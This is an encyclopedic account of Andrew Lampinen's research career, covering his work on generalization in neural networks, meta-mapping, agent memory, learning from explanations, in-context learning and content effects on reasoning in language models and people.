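# Andrew Lampinen: career and research from Stanford to Google DeepMind and Anthropic

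## Education and doctoral research at Stanford, to 2020

Andrew Lampinen is a cognitive scientist who studies how people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn, generalize and reason. He earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics and physics from the University of California, Berkeley, and a PhD in cognitive psychology from Stanford University. He then joined DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where he became a Staff Research Scientist. By late May 2026 he had moved to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

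### Basic concepts

A neural network is a computer program made of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activity affects the next. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. The network's representation of an input is the pattern of activity that the input produces inside it. Networks can represent whole tasks and concepts in the same way. Generalization means performing correctly on cases that differ from the training cases. For example, a network that has memorized the labels of a thousand photographs but mislabels new ones has not generalized.

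A reinforcement learning agent is a system that learns from rewards how to act in an environment, such as a video game. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and can then answer questions or carry out tasks. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights of an already trained model. In-context learning is the use of information or examples in the model's input, without changing its weights. For example, a good language model can translate a new English sentence into French when its input also includes a few English sentences with their French translations. In his doctoral dissertation, *A computational framework for learning and transforming task representations*, Lampinen (2020) used this case to argue that what looks like adaptation to a new task can also count as ordinary generalization.

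### Berkeley, Stanford and McClelland

Lampinen's grandfather taught him mathematics and physics from a young age, and his mother, a programmer, homeschooled him. His mentors at Berkeley included the physicist Yury Kolomensky and the mathematician Bernd Sturmfels, and he also spent time at Johns Hopkins University before Stanford. He names James McClelland as his doctoral adviser in a biography for Underline, a site that hosts conference talks. A National Science Foundation fellowship supported him. He interned in 2017 at Magenta, a group within Google Brain, and in 2019 at DeepMind with Adam Santoro and Felix Hill, who he says particularly influenced his thinking about how systematic behavior arises.

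McClelland is one of the founders of connectionism, which explains thought with networks of simple units. A connectionist model stores its knowledge in the strengths of its connections, not in a separate list of rules or facts, and learning changes those strengths a little with each experience. Similar inputs pass through the same connections and tend to produce similar outputs, so the network generalizes to some extent automatically. Lampinen focused on a drawback of this design. Because learning a task spreads the knowledge over thousands of weights, the network cannot easily use that knowledge for another task.

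Critics of connectionism, such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor, have long held that human thought combines parts according to rules and that a model of the mind needs this compositional structure from the start. McClelland answered that structured behavior can emerge from learning when the experience has structure. Lampinen took the same side in a 2017 commentary with McClelland and two other colleagues, and he continued the argument in his dissertation.

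He also adopted McClelland's theory of complementary learning systems, in which a slow system builds good representations over years and a fast one, centered on the hippocampus, stores individual experiences. A network that trains only on new material can lose what it learned before, and replaying old experiences alongside the new ones protects against this. In 2020, McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Lampinen found that replay can be efficient, at least in some circumstances, because the learner needs to revisit old items only in proportion to how closely they relate to the new ones.

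### Transfer in people and in linear networks

Lampinen treats flexibility as a matter of transfer, meaning whether knowledge from one situation applies in another. People often fail to transfer what they have learned. In one study that Lampinen cites, participants worked through Socrates' lesson on doubling the area of a square, and nearly half then could not do it for a square of a different size.

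Some psychologists blamed such failures on teaching examples that were too concrete. In *Different Presentations of a Mathematical Concept Can Support Learning in Complementary Ways* (2018), Lampinen and McClelland doubted that presentations of a concept fall on a single scale from concrete to abstract, because a mathematical concept has many distinct aspects to understand. In their experiments, people who saw two different presentations of a concept learned better overall than people who saw only one, but were not significantly better at extracting the formal principle. This result counts against the common view that comparing examples is enough to produce abstraction. Lampinen and McClelland also argued that familiar knowledge can mislead students when two problems have the same mathematical form but differ at the level at which the student engages with them.

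With the Stanford theorist Surya Ganguli, Lampinen studied transfer in networks simple enough to analyze exactly. Large networks can memorize random labels, yet they generalize well on real data, and theories based on a network's size cannot explain why. In *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning*, Lampinen and Ganguli (2018) addressed this problem for deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. A network with one hidden layer computes $y = W_2 W_1 x$. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the two-layer network learns differently because the change in each layer depends on the current weights of the other.

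In their set-up a "teacher" network produces outputs that follow a few underlying patterns, the authors add random noise, and a "student" network learns from the result. Each pattern links one combination of input features to one combination of outputs, with a strength $\hat{s}$ in the training data. A student that starts from small weights picks up a pattern rather suddenly, at about the time

$$t \approx \frac{\tau}{2\hat{s}} \ln\left(\frac{\hat{s}}{\epsilon} - 1\right),$$

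where $\epsilon$ is the pattern's small initial strength in the student and $\tau$ is the inverse of the learning rate. Strong patterns therefore come first. Since noise contaminates the strongest patterns least, a student that stops training at the right moment has learned most of the real structure and little of the noise. Its error at that point depends mainly on the task and hardly at all on the size of the network.

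In the theory, whether a second task helps depends on how strong each task's patterns are relative to the noise and how much the input features used by the tasks overlap. A pattern is detectable in the training data only if its strength relative to the noise exceeds $A^{1/4}$, where $A$ is the number of outputs divided by the number of inputs. For example, if two tasks each have $A = 0.25$ and a single pattern of strength 0.65, the threshold is 0.71 and the network can't learn either task alone. Training on both together doubles the number of outputs, which raises the threshold to 0.84. If the two patterns use the same input features, their combined strength is $\sqrt{0.65^2 + 0.65^2} = 0.92$, so the network can learn them. If they use unrelated features, the network still can't learn either. Adding an unrelated task can also prevent the network from learning a pattern it could otherwise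 learn, such as one of strength 0.75, which is above the threshold for one task but below the threshold for both.

These results concern linear networks, and Lampinen was cautious about them. In 2020 he wrote that the field did not yet understand generalization well enough to say how to build models that generalize better. Other researchers continued this theoretical work without him. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) gives exact learning dynamics for deep linear networks, and *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* (2024) cites his paper with Ganguli.

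### Meta-mapping

The dissertation starts from the observation that a person who has always tried to win at poker can easily switch to trying to lose, and will do reasonably well on the first attempt. Deep networks of the time usually could not do this, because training had fitted their weights to winning. Psychologists and computer scientists call success on a task without any data from it "zero-shot" performance. Lampinen and McClelland proposed meta-mapping, a method for performing a new task by transforming the representation of a known one. They presented an early version in *Zero-shot task adaptation by homoiconic meta-mapping* (2019) and the main account in *Transforming task representations to perform novel tasks* (2020), published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences.

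The method treats a task as a function from inputs to outputs. In a simplified version of poker, the input is a hand of two cards and the output is a bet. The system builds a representation of the game from a set of examples, each consisting of a hand, a bet and the resulting gain or loss. One network encodes each example as a list of numbers, keeps the largest value at each position across all the examples, and processes the combined list further to produce a single list of 512 numbers, $z_{\text{poker}}$, which represents the game. The system can also build such a representation from a short verbal description.

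A second network, $H$, converts $z_{\text{poker}}$ into weights for a third network, $T$, which uses them to turn a hand into a bet. Changing the task representation therefore changes how $T$ plays, without retraining.

The transformation from winning to losing is itself a function, one that takes a task and returns a task, so the same networks can learn it in the same way. Here the examples are pairs of task representations: winning at blackjack with losing at blackjack, winning at hearts with losing at hearts. From these the system builds a representation of the transformation, $z_{\text{lose}}$. During training it sees some of the pairs, applies the transformation to the winning version of another game, and adjusts its weights to bring the output closer to the representation of losing at that game. Applying the transformation to poker is then one step:

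$$z_{\text{losing poker}} = T\big(H(z_{\text{lose}}),\, z_{\text{poker}}\big).$$

The system plays with $z_{\text{losing poker}}$ exactly as it would with any other task representation.

Lampinen and McClelland proved that it is not enough to use the simpler method of adding one fixed list of numbers to every task representation, as some researchers do with representations of words. Squaring, for example, turns the constants 2 and −2 into the same number, whereas adding the same list to two different representations always leaves them different.

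For the poker test they used five card games with eight variants each, 40 tasks in all. They trained the network on 36 and held back the four variants that involve losing at poker, so it could learn how to switch from winning to losing only from the other four games. On the held-back variants, the network earned 85% of what a perfect player would expect to earn (95% confidence interval 79 to 90%). Nineteen people who learned the poker-like game and were then told to try to lose averaged 64%.

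The test shows that a network can reverse a strategy it has only ever used in one direction, if it has seen the same reversal elsewhere. It does not show that the network adapts better than people. The participants averaged 64% whether they were trying to win or lose, although individuals varied a great deal, while the network dropped from nearly perfect play. The network had also practiced losing at four similar games, which the participants had not done in the experiment.

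The method also worked in other settings. With polynomials, the transformations included squaring, multiplying by a constant and swapping variables. The network scored 89% on new polynomials when it had trained on the transformation, and 85.5% when it had to infer a new transformation from examples alone. In a small grid-world game, a reinforcement learning agent had always been rewarded for picking up red objects and penalized for picking up blue ones. When the two colors switched roles, it achieved 88% of the best possible reward. On a version in which it had to push the objects off the board, the mean was 72%, with a wide confidence interval of 42 to 95%. The researchers chose when to stop training for each of these two games by looking at performance on the other, so the scores partly reflect knowledge of a held-back task.

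Lampinen and McClelland also trained agents on descriptions of other games, then had them play the new game from its description alone. These agents scored −93% and −80%, meaning they mostly kept choosing the wrong color. Agents that received a description of the transformation in words and applied it as a meta-mapping scored 69% and 75%. Language alone matched meta-mapping in only one domain, classifying images by shape and color, where every new concept was closely related to concepts in the training set.

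Lampinen and McClelland took the results as support for the view that systematic behavior can emerge from experience, since the ideas of losing and of swapping variables had not been programmed into the network. They acknowledged an important limitation, which was that the network depended on structured training. The training tasks had been sorted into pairs, and the pairs that illustrated the same relationship had been marked. A long-term goal was a system that could discover such relationships for itself. They had also tested only small, simple domains, with a task network too basic for many cognitive tasks.

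The dissertation won one of the Cognitive Science Society's six Glushko Dissertation Prizes in 2021, but Lampinen's home page, written during his DeepMind years, does not list meta-mapping among his representative lines of work. Other researchers made progress using language alone, the approach that had done so badly in the grid world, with models that had already learned from large amounts of text. In *Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons*, for example, networks trained on 45 tasks attempted five new ones from written instructions, and their success depended heavily on which language model encoded the instructions. Lampinen had partly anticipated this progress. In 2020 he described language models' ability to translate or summarize without special training as rudimentary, but also as an impressive demonstration of how much structure a system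 can extract by learning to predict. Language models now routinely take on new tasks from an instruction or a few examples.

Lampinen continued to pursue the question behind meta-mapping after he moved on from the method. His dissertation briefly mentions a 1929 study of latent learning, in which animals learn things about their surroundings that are not useful at the time and use them later. In September 2025, he announced a paper on latent learning and why AI systems so often fail to reuse their experience in this way.

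## Agents, explanations and in-context learning at DeepMind, 2020 to 2022

Lampinen submitted his dissertation in June 2020. He had joined DeepMind by May 2021, when the listing for an online seminar, *Transforming task representations* (2021), gave it as his affiliation. He was a Research Scientist in 2022, when the AI company Imbue interviewed him for its podcast episode *Andrew Lampinen, DeepMind*. By December 2023, when he recorded an episode of the Causal Bandits Podcast, he was a Senior Research Scientist. He later became a Staff Research Scientist, the title on his home page.

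### Papers from the internship period

Lampinen published with DeepMind staff before he finished his doctorate. Two of these papers appeared at the 2020 International Conference on Learning Representations. According to a footnote in one, *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019), he did the work during a DeepMind internship. The other probably came from the same internship. It lists both DeepMind and Stanford as his affiliations and does not mention an internship, but it dates from September 2019 and Adam Santoro, one of his two internship hosts, is a co-author.

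The paper with Felix Hill, his other host, addressed Fodor's challenge to connectionism. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had pointed out that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", a property they called systematicity. Hill and Lampinen asked under what conditions an ordinary neural network shows this property. They trained a reinforcement learning agent to follow short written instructions in a simulated 3D room. The agent learned to find every object in a set but to lift only some of them. When told to lift the others, it did so almost perfectly. In a similar test, it put objects on a bed or a tray with over 90% accuracy, although it had only lifted those objects before.

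Negation was harder. The researchers trained the agent on instructions such as "find something that is not a box" for some objects, then tested it on the rest. With six objects in the negation training, it scored 40%, worse than guessing between the two objects in the room. Its score rose to 60% with 40 training objects and 78% with 100.

Generalization depended on the agent's surroundings as well as the number of training examples. Hill and colleagues built a version of the putting task in a flat grid that the agent saw from above, and reduced the number of training objects in both the grid and the 3D room. Accuracy on new combinations was 63% in the room and 40% in the grid. When they restricted the agent's view of the grid to a small area centered on itself, accuracy rose to 60%, so most of the difference came from the agent's point of view rather than the third dimension. These averages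 come from only five agents per condition, and handling objects in the simulation is much simpler than in reality. Still, the same network generalized better in one setting than in another, so failing an abstract test doesn't by itself show that neural networks can't generalize systematically.

The second paper dealt with tasks so hard that an agent almost never earns the reward it needs to learn. Human teachers solve this problem with a curriculum that starts with easier tasks. In *Automated curricula through setter-solver interactions* (2019), Racanière, Lampinen and colleagues trained one network, the setter, to choose goals for an agent, the solver. A third network, the judge, learned to predict the probability that the solver would reach a given goal. The researchers rewarded the setter for proposing goals that were possible, that matched a requested difficulty according to the judge,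 and that differed from one another. As the solver improved, it could reach goals that had been too hard before.

In one environment, the goal was to have a particular color in the center of view. Some of the trained agents learned to carry a yellow object to a blue one and look at the boundary between them, which produced a green that was not otherwise in the room. The method outperformed earlier ones, including in environments where the possible goals changed from one episode to the next. Racanière and colleagues also found it useful to steer the setter toward the tasks they cared about, because some difficult tasks, such as teaching a self-driving car to do flips, are not helpful.

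### Symbols as conventions

Santoro had worked on neural networks with added memory and on whether networks can reason about relations between objects. He and Lampinen shared first authorship of a theoretical paper on what it means for a machine to use symbols. They opposed a view that goes back to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who argued in the 1970s that symbols are the basis of intelligent action. Newell and Simon's programs stored symbols as discrete items and manipulated them with formal rules. More recent critics of neural networks, such as Gary Marcus, have called for a return to such methods, often combined with neural networks. Their main evidence is that people combine familiar parts in new ways fairly reliably, while neural networks have often failed to do so. Like Fodor, they conclude that a system needs built-in rules for combining parts.

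In *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoro, Lampinen and colleagues started instead from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's account of signs. Peirce distinguished symbols, which are linked to their meanings only by agreement, from signs that resemble what they stand for and signs that have a physical connection to it. A flag, for example, stands for a particular country because people agree that it does. A symbol therefore needs someone to interpret it, and no internal format is enough to make something a symbol. Santoro and Lampinen concluded that researchers should judge a system by how it takes part in conventions about meaning.

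They described several aspects of this behavior. A symbol user can learn existing conventions, such as a word from its definition, and create new ones, as biologists did with the term "gene". Each symbol's meaning depends on the other symbols in its system. People can also change meanings deliberately, as mathematicians did when they extended the concept of number to include complex numbers, which let them describe new phenomena. A fluent user also understands why a step in its reasoning makes sense and can explain it to others. These abilities come in degrees, in both children and machines.

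The AI systems of the time were mainly receptive by these criteria. A large language model could use and conjugate an invented verb after reading its definition, but there was little evidence that it would coin a useful term to help it reach a goal or propose a better definition of an old one. Santoro and colleagues also found little evidence that models understood their own reasoning. These judgments date from 2021 and early 2022, and those about mathematical reasoning in particular are now outdated.

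They replied to the advocates of built-in symbols partly with evidence that adults are only 70 to 90% accurate when combining parts in new ways, even in fairly simple artificial tasks. Perfect consistency therefore can't be a requirement for using symbols. Natural language is probably not strictly compositional either, and a system that assumes it is will miss some of its structure. Even mathematicians, whose work Newell and Simon had described as a game with meaningless tokens, rely on meaning to decide which of many valid steps is worth taking. The mathematician Paul Cohen wrote that he had never managed to analyze proofs as such a game.

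Santoro and Lampinen proposed training machine learning systems on large amounts of human social interaction, in which people constantly negotiate what words mean. They cited a DeepMind project in which agents learned from more than 600,000 episodes of people giving each other instructions in a virtual playroom.

The paper's argument about what to measure is stronger than its argument against built-in symbols. A system that combined built-in symbols with learning could pass the same behavioral tests, and the paper accepts that if some mechanism is essential, performance on rich tasks should reveal it. The paper favors learning largely because researchers have tended to get better results as they removed hand-designed knowledge, as with DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero. AlphaZero is an awkward example because its designers still wrote its search procedure by hand,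 as the paper notes when it argues that AlphaZero cannot explain its own reasoning.

In the 2022 interview with Imbue, Lampinen said he would ultimately like to train an agent in an environment like that of a human child, who agrees on meanings with friends and family when they invent imaginary worlds. He returned to the role of symbols on the Causal Bandits Podcast in 2023, where he described logical systems as useful tools for an intelligent system but not part of intelligence itself. He argued that people are poor at formal reasoning without years of training and have built tools such as proof systems to compensate. He expected the most general AI systems to work the same way, with a flexible learned system in control that uses a logical one when a problem suits it. He also warned that tightly constraining how a system reasons makes it fragile, because the system fails when the world doesn't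 match its designers' assumptions.

### A memory organized in chunks

At DeepMind Lampinen also worked on episodic memory, the memory of specific past experiences. Psychologists have compared it to mental time travel, since a person can recall an event in sequence without going through everything that has happened since. Agents at the time could not do this well. Hill and other colleagues had shown that an agent could learn an object's name from a single exposure, but it lost that knowledge at the end of each episode.

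Stephanie Chan joined Lampinen and Hill on this problem. According to The Transmitter's profile *Stephanie Chan*, she studied physics and brain and cognitive sciences at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, then earned a PhD in neuroscience at Princeton, where she used brain imaging and models of behavior to study learning, memory and decision-making. She worked at startups in Boston, Barcelona and Hong Kong before DeepMind. In 2021 she, Lampinen, Santoro and Hill also wrote *Publishing fast and slow*, a commentary on research practice. Lampinen later summarized it as advising AI researchers to write more reviews and meta-analyses, and psychologists to publish more incremental papers.

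Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards mental time travel*, introduced the Hierarchical Chunk Attention Memory, or HCAM. It builds on attention, the mechanism at the center of the transformer networks used for language. Attention compares the current input with each stored item, gives each item a weight according to its relevance, and combines the items using those weights. A standard transformer compares the input with every time step in a fixed window. HCAM works in stages:

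1. It divides the agent's past into chunks of equal length, such as 32 time steps, and stores the full sequence of internal activity for each chunk.
2. It stores a summary of each chunk, which is simply the average of that activity.
3. When the agent needs to remember something, HCAM compares the current input with the summaries and selects the few most relevant chunks.
4. It applies ordinary attention to the individual time steps inside those chunks, and adds up the results in proportion to each chunk's relevance.

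If $x$ is the current input, $S$ the set of summaries and $Q$ a learned transformation, the relevance scores are

$$R = \text{softmax}\big(Q(x) \cdot S\big),$$

where softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The memory then returns

$$\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top-}k} R_i \cdot \text{Attention}(x, C_i),$$

where $C_i$ is the full content of chunk $i$ and $k$ is the number of selected chunks. With 100 chunks of 32 steps and $k = 8$, the memory makes 100 comparisons with summaries and 256 with individual steps. Full attention would need 3,200.

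In the Ballet task, the agent stands in a 2D room surrounded by dancers of different shapes and colors. Each dancer in turn performs a 16-step dance, with a pause of 16 or 48 steps between dances. The agent is then told to go to the dancer who did a particular dance, such as a square. No single step identifies a dance, so the agent has to remember the sequence. Lampinen and Chan compared HCAM with two existing types of memory. TransformerXL applies attention to individual steps in a window of the recent past, and an LSTM compresses the past into a single state that it keeps updating. The table gives the average percentage of correct choices over three runs.

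| Task | HCAM | TransformerXL | LSTM | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dances, short pauses | 99.8 | 96.9 | 97.4 | 50 |
| 8 dances, short pauses | 98.1 | 65.7 | 25.2 | 12.5 |
| 8 dances, long pauses | 97.2 | 49.2 | 29.7 | 12.5 |

With eight dances and short pauses, the whole episode fit inside TransformerXL's window, so the necessary information was available but hard to retrieve. Selecting a few individual time steps instead of chunks did not help TransformerXL, which suggests that HCAM's two-level structure matters, not only its narrower focus. HCAM also performed well with other chunk sizes, so its advantage did not depend on aligning chunks with the dances.

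Agents with the HCAM memory also found objects hidden in identical boxes after 30-second delays with 92% accuracy, against 46% for TransformerXL. In a word-learning task, the researchers trained agents to remember new words only until the end of an episode, then tested them on words from several episodes earlier. HCAM scored 83% and TransformerXL 49%. Shortly before publication, the team discovered a configuration error that had given HCAM a longer short-term window than intended. Correcting it made the word-learning results somewhat worse, so the team reported easier versions of some tests, but HCAM still scored higher than TransformerXL.

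Lampinen and colleagues acknowledged that the system has to keep every past step in computer memory, which would be hard to scale to a human lifetime. Storing only what seems important would save space, but the agent might then be unable to recall something that only later proved useful, which is the problem of latent learning.

### Learning from explanations

Ishita Dasgupta had shown with other colleagues that agents could learn to work out causes in simple settings by intervening and observing the results. She then studied with Lampinen, Chan, Hill, Santoro and others whether language could help agents do this in richer environments. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021), Lampinen, Roy and colleagues defined an explanation as language that relates a situation and the agent's behavior to the structure of the task. For example, "Turning on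 the oven heats it up, to prepare for baking" is an explanation, but "The oven is silver" usually is not.

The main task was to pick the odd one out of four objects. For example, one object might be green while the others were purple. Each shape and texture appeared on two objects, so an agent that looked at only three of the objects could not tell which feature mattered. During training, a program generated two kinds of explanation. One described the relevant properties of the object in front of the agent, and the other explained why the agent's choice was right or wrong. The agent had to predict these explanations, rather than receive them as input, as an extra task alongside earning rewards. This training changed the representations it used for choosing. The researchers then tested the agent without explanations.

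Agents that learned to predict explanations solved the task more than 90% of the time in both 2D and 3D environments. Without explanations, agents in 3D stayed near chance. In 2D they learned to use only position and color, the easiest features, and failed when shape or texture was relevant. Agents that learned to reconstruct the whole image, which contains far more information than a sentence, still performed poorly without explanations, so extra information alone did not account for the difference.

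Another experiment used confounded features, which always occur together, so rewards alone cannot show which one matters. In training, the correct object was unique in color, shape and texture. In the test, one object was unique in color, another in shape and a third in texture. Agents trained without explanations mostly chose by color. Agents trained with explanations that mentioned only one feature chose by that feature more than 85% of the time, whether it was color, shape or texture. The rewards were the same for all the agents, so the explanations determined which of several equally successful rules they learned.

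In the last experiment, agents had to find out for themselves which feature determined the reward. It was the same feature in all four rounds of an episode. In each of the first three rounds, the agent could use a "magic wand" to change the color, shape or texture of one object, and then choose an object that had become unique. If it made an object unique in color and earned a reward for choosing it, color was the relevant feature. The wand did not work in the fourth round, which was worth ten times as much. Agents trained with explanations learned to experiment and then chose correctly, while agents trained without them did not learn the task.

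A program with access to the answer generated these explanations, and in the wand experiment they explicitly identified the relevant feature. The results therefore show that explanations help when someone understands the task well enough to write them. Lampinen and colleagues suggested that people could annotate recordings of an agent's behavior. On the Causal Bandits Podcast in 2023, Lampinen said the approach is harder to use with language models because researchers know much less about the structure of text from the internet.

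In the 2022 paper *Can language models learn from explanations in context?*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues tested language models on 40 difficult tasks, using prompts whose examples included explanations of the answers. The explanations improved performance, but only in large models.

### Why in-context learning emerges

By then large language models could learn in context, although nobody had trained them specifically to do so. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro, Lampinen and colleagues looked for the cause in the training data. They trained small transformers on image sequences whose statistics they could control exactly. Each sequence showed eight labelled handwritten characters, followed by a ninth whose label the model had to predict.

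A model could succeed either by memorizing each character's label during training, which the researchers called in-weights learning, or by finding a matching character earlier in the sequence and copying its label, which is in-context learning. They tested in-weights learning with familiar characters that did not appear earlier in the sequence. They tested in-context learning with characters that were not in the training data and had newly assigned labels.

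They found that in-context learning depended on "bursty" data, in which an item appears several times close together and then not for a long time. Ordinary text is bursty because a person's name, for example, may be rare in general but occur many times in one article. In the bursty sequences, the character to be labeled had already appeared three times. A second character also appeared three times, so the model could not simply choose the most common label. The larger the share of bursty sequences in training, the better the models learned in context and the worse they learned in weights. Increasing the number of different characters, which made each one rarer, had a similar effect.

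A model could learn both to memorize characters and to learn from context when a few characters were very common and most were rare, roughly like words in natural language, although it had first seemed that a model could do only one or the other. In this pattern, called a Zipfian distribution, an item's frequency is about inversely proportional to its rank. A model can then memorize the common items but still needs context for the rare ones. The architecture also mattered, since recurrent networks such as LSTMs did not learn in context from the same data.

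In *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning in an in-context classification task* (2023), Gautam Reddy reproduced the main effects of the training data in a much simpler network. He traced the sudden appearance of in-context learning to an induction head, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current item and copies what came after it. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh, Chan and colleagues trained models for longer and found that in-context learning often faded as in-weights learning took over, even though the models' predictions kept improving. A penalty on large weights helped to preserve in-context learning.

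## Comparing language models with people and testing how they generalize, 2022 to 2025

### Content effects on reasoning

People make many logical errors, partly because a problem's subject matter or believability influences their reasoning when only its logical form should matter. This influence is called a content effect. Researchers who doubt that language models can reason often point to the models' logical errors. Ishita Dasgupta and Lampinen, as equal contributors, led a study of whether language models show the same content effects as people. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), the final version of the study, appeared in the journal PNAS Nexus.

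The team wrote new problems because models might have seen the classic ones in training. They tested five main models: Chinchilla, medium and large versions of PaLM 2, Flan-PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. They also recruited 625 people in the United Kingdom, and each person answered one question from each of three tasks.

The easiest task was natural language inference. Participants completed a sentence such as "If seas are bigger than puddles, then puddles are..." with either "smaller than seas" or "bigger than seas". In another version, the premise was that seas are smaller than puddles, so the correct answer contradicted common knowledge. People and models both scored highly, and believability had no significant effect on their accuracy.

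The second task was to judge whether a syllogism is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its two premises are. Here is a syllogism with a believable conclusion:

- Every student reads.
- Some readers write essays.
- So some students write essays.

People often call this argument valid, but it is not. The readers who write essays might all be journalists, in which case the premises would be true even if no student had ever written an essay. The next syllogism has the same form and an unbelievable conclusion:

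- Every student reads.
- Some readers are professors.
- So some students are professors.

This argument is invalid for the same reason, since the readers who are professors might not be students, but people are much less likely to accept it.

In the experiment, people and all five models judged syllogisms more accurately when belief and logic agreed. The main error was accepting believable conclusions that did not follow from the premises. The published text gives few percentages, but some can be worked out from the statistical appendix of the preprint, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues' *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022). Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Chinchilla was right on 75% of syllogisms when belief and logic agreed and 44% when they conflicted. Flan-PaLM 2 scored 92% and 50%, and the medium PaLM 2 scored 85% and 27%.

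The third task was the Wason selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in the 1960s. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show D, F, 3 and 7. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that every card with a D has a 3 on its back. The correct choices are D and 7, because only a D paired with something other than 3 can break the rule. Most people choose D, but many add the 3, which can't break the rule whatever is on the back. People do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". They realize they need to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

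Participants in the new study did not do significantly better than chance overall (17% for choosing two cards out of four), even after the team recruited another 360 people and offered a bonus for a correct answer. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, did better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones, at about 38% and 16% respectively in the preprint's regression. The large models generally outscored people. All five models did better on realistic rules, although the difference was only marginally significant for two of them.

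The models' advantage on realistic rules depended on more than familiar words. When the team changed a sensible rule about skydivers to contradict common knowledge, requiring a wetsuit instead of a parachute, the models generally fell to about chance. But they did well above chance on rules that combined unrelated parts, such as "If they are doctors, then they must have a parachute."

The size of these content effects depends on how researchers score the models. Lampinen and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers, correcting for how likely each answer was without the question. Without the correction, several models called every syllogism valid, and the large PaLM 2 scored over 75% on every kind of Wason problem. The direction of the effects mostly stayed the same, so it is better established than their size.

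### Similar behavior and shared mechanisms

Lampinen and Dasgupta found that a single neural network produced both biased and logical answers. Asking a strong model to reason step by step, and showing it how, moved it from strong bias to fairly high accuracy on arbitrary Wason rules. These results count against the conclusion of some AI researchers that neural networks provide only fast, intuitive reasoning and need a separate symbolic program for slow, logical reasoning. Content effects had helped persuade many psychologists that people have these two systems of reasoning.

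The models may have acquired their biases by copying human mistakes in their training text. Or they may have learned to favor believable conclusions because most of what people write is believable, so favoring them improves prediction. People might favor such conclusions for a similar reason, since most situations they meet are familiar. The experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations, so Lampinen and colleagues proposed changing the training data and observing whether the effects still emerge.

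Similar scores are also weak evidence that people and models reason in the same way. On the Wason task, people tended to choose the cards named in the rule, while models made that mistake less often and more often chose a card that the rule did not apply to. On the other two tasks, models were less confident on problems that took people longer, which is a closer parallel. That could still happen if the same problems were hard for two different processes.

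Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for the mechanism inside models. They first measured the content effect as

$$CE = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(A_{v,p} - A_{v,i}) + (A_{n,i} - A_{n,p})\big],$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $v$ and $n$ stand for valid and invalid arguments, and $p$ and $i$ for plausible and implausible conclusions. For example, the model Qwen2.5-32B scored 100% on valid arguments with plausible conclusions and 61% on those with implausible ones, a gap of 39 points. On invalid arguments the gap was 31 points in favor of implausible conclusions, so the content effect was 35 points. When the model reasoned step by step, the effect fell to about 10 points. For the newer Qwen3-14B it fell from 21 points to 1.

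They then took the difference between the model's average internal activity when it answered "valid" and when it answered "invalid". This difference is a direction in the model's representations that stands for validity, and they found a direction for plausibility in the same way. The two directions were much more alike than chance or the shared yes-or-no format would explain, with a similarity of 0.53 to 0.64 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. Adding the plausibility direction to the model's activity could change its judgment of whether an argument was valid. This is good evidence about how these models confuse the two ideas, but not about whether human brains do so in the same way.

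### Tests of newer models

In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. Twelve did better when a conclusion's validity matched its believability, and the average advantage across all 14 was 10.8 points. The four most accurate models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model GPT-OSS-20B, scored at least 99% overall, with a difference of less than two points between the two conditions.

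The larger effects in weak models are hard to interpret. Poddar and colleagues counted nonsense syllogisms as unbelievable, so most problems in the "agree" group were invalid and most in the "conflict" group were valid. A model that rejected every argument would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, an apparent bias of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B, which had the largest measured bias at 47 points, rejected most valid arguments. This problem hardly affects the best models because they made few errors.

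Language models' accuracy on the Wason task still varies widely with the content of the rule. In *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on rules about duties, such as "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves", and on arbitrary rules about letters and numbers. All nine did better on the duty rules. The strongest, gpt-oss-120b, scored 100% on duty rules and 70% on arbitrary ones, while Qwen3-14B scored 97.5% and 52.5%. The duty rules also made more practical sense, so the comparison does not separate the effect of duty from that of familiar content.

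Reducing content effects was the goal of a shared task at SemEval-2026, a competition for language-processing systems. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), one entry, used a language model to translate each argument into formal logic and a theorem prover to check it. This resembles the arrangement Lampinen described on the Causal Bandits Podcast, in which a learned system uses logic as a tool, although here the designers decided in advance when to use it.

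### Nested grammar and fair comparison

In October 2022, Lampinen examined nested grammar, which people seemed clearly better at handling than language models. Yair Lakretz and colleagues had tested sentences with one clause nested inside another, such as "The actors that the teacher near the windows watches are famous." The verb "watches" has to agree with "teacher", although the plural "windows" is closer. Language models often chose the wrong verb form in the hardest sentences, and Lakretz's team concluded that the models could not handle nested grammar as people do.

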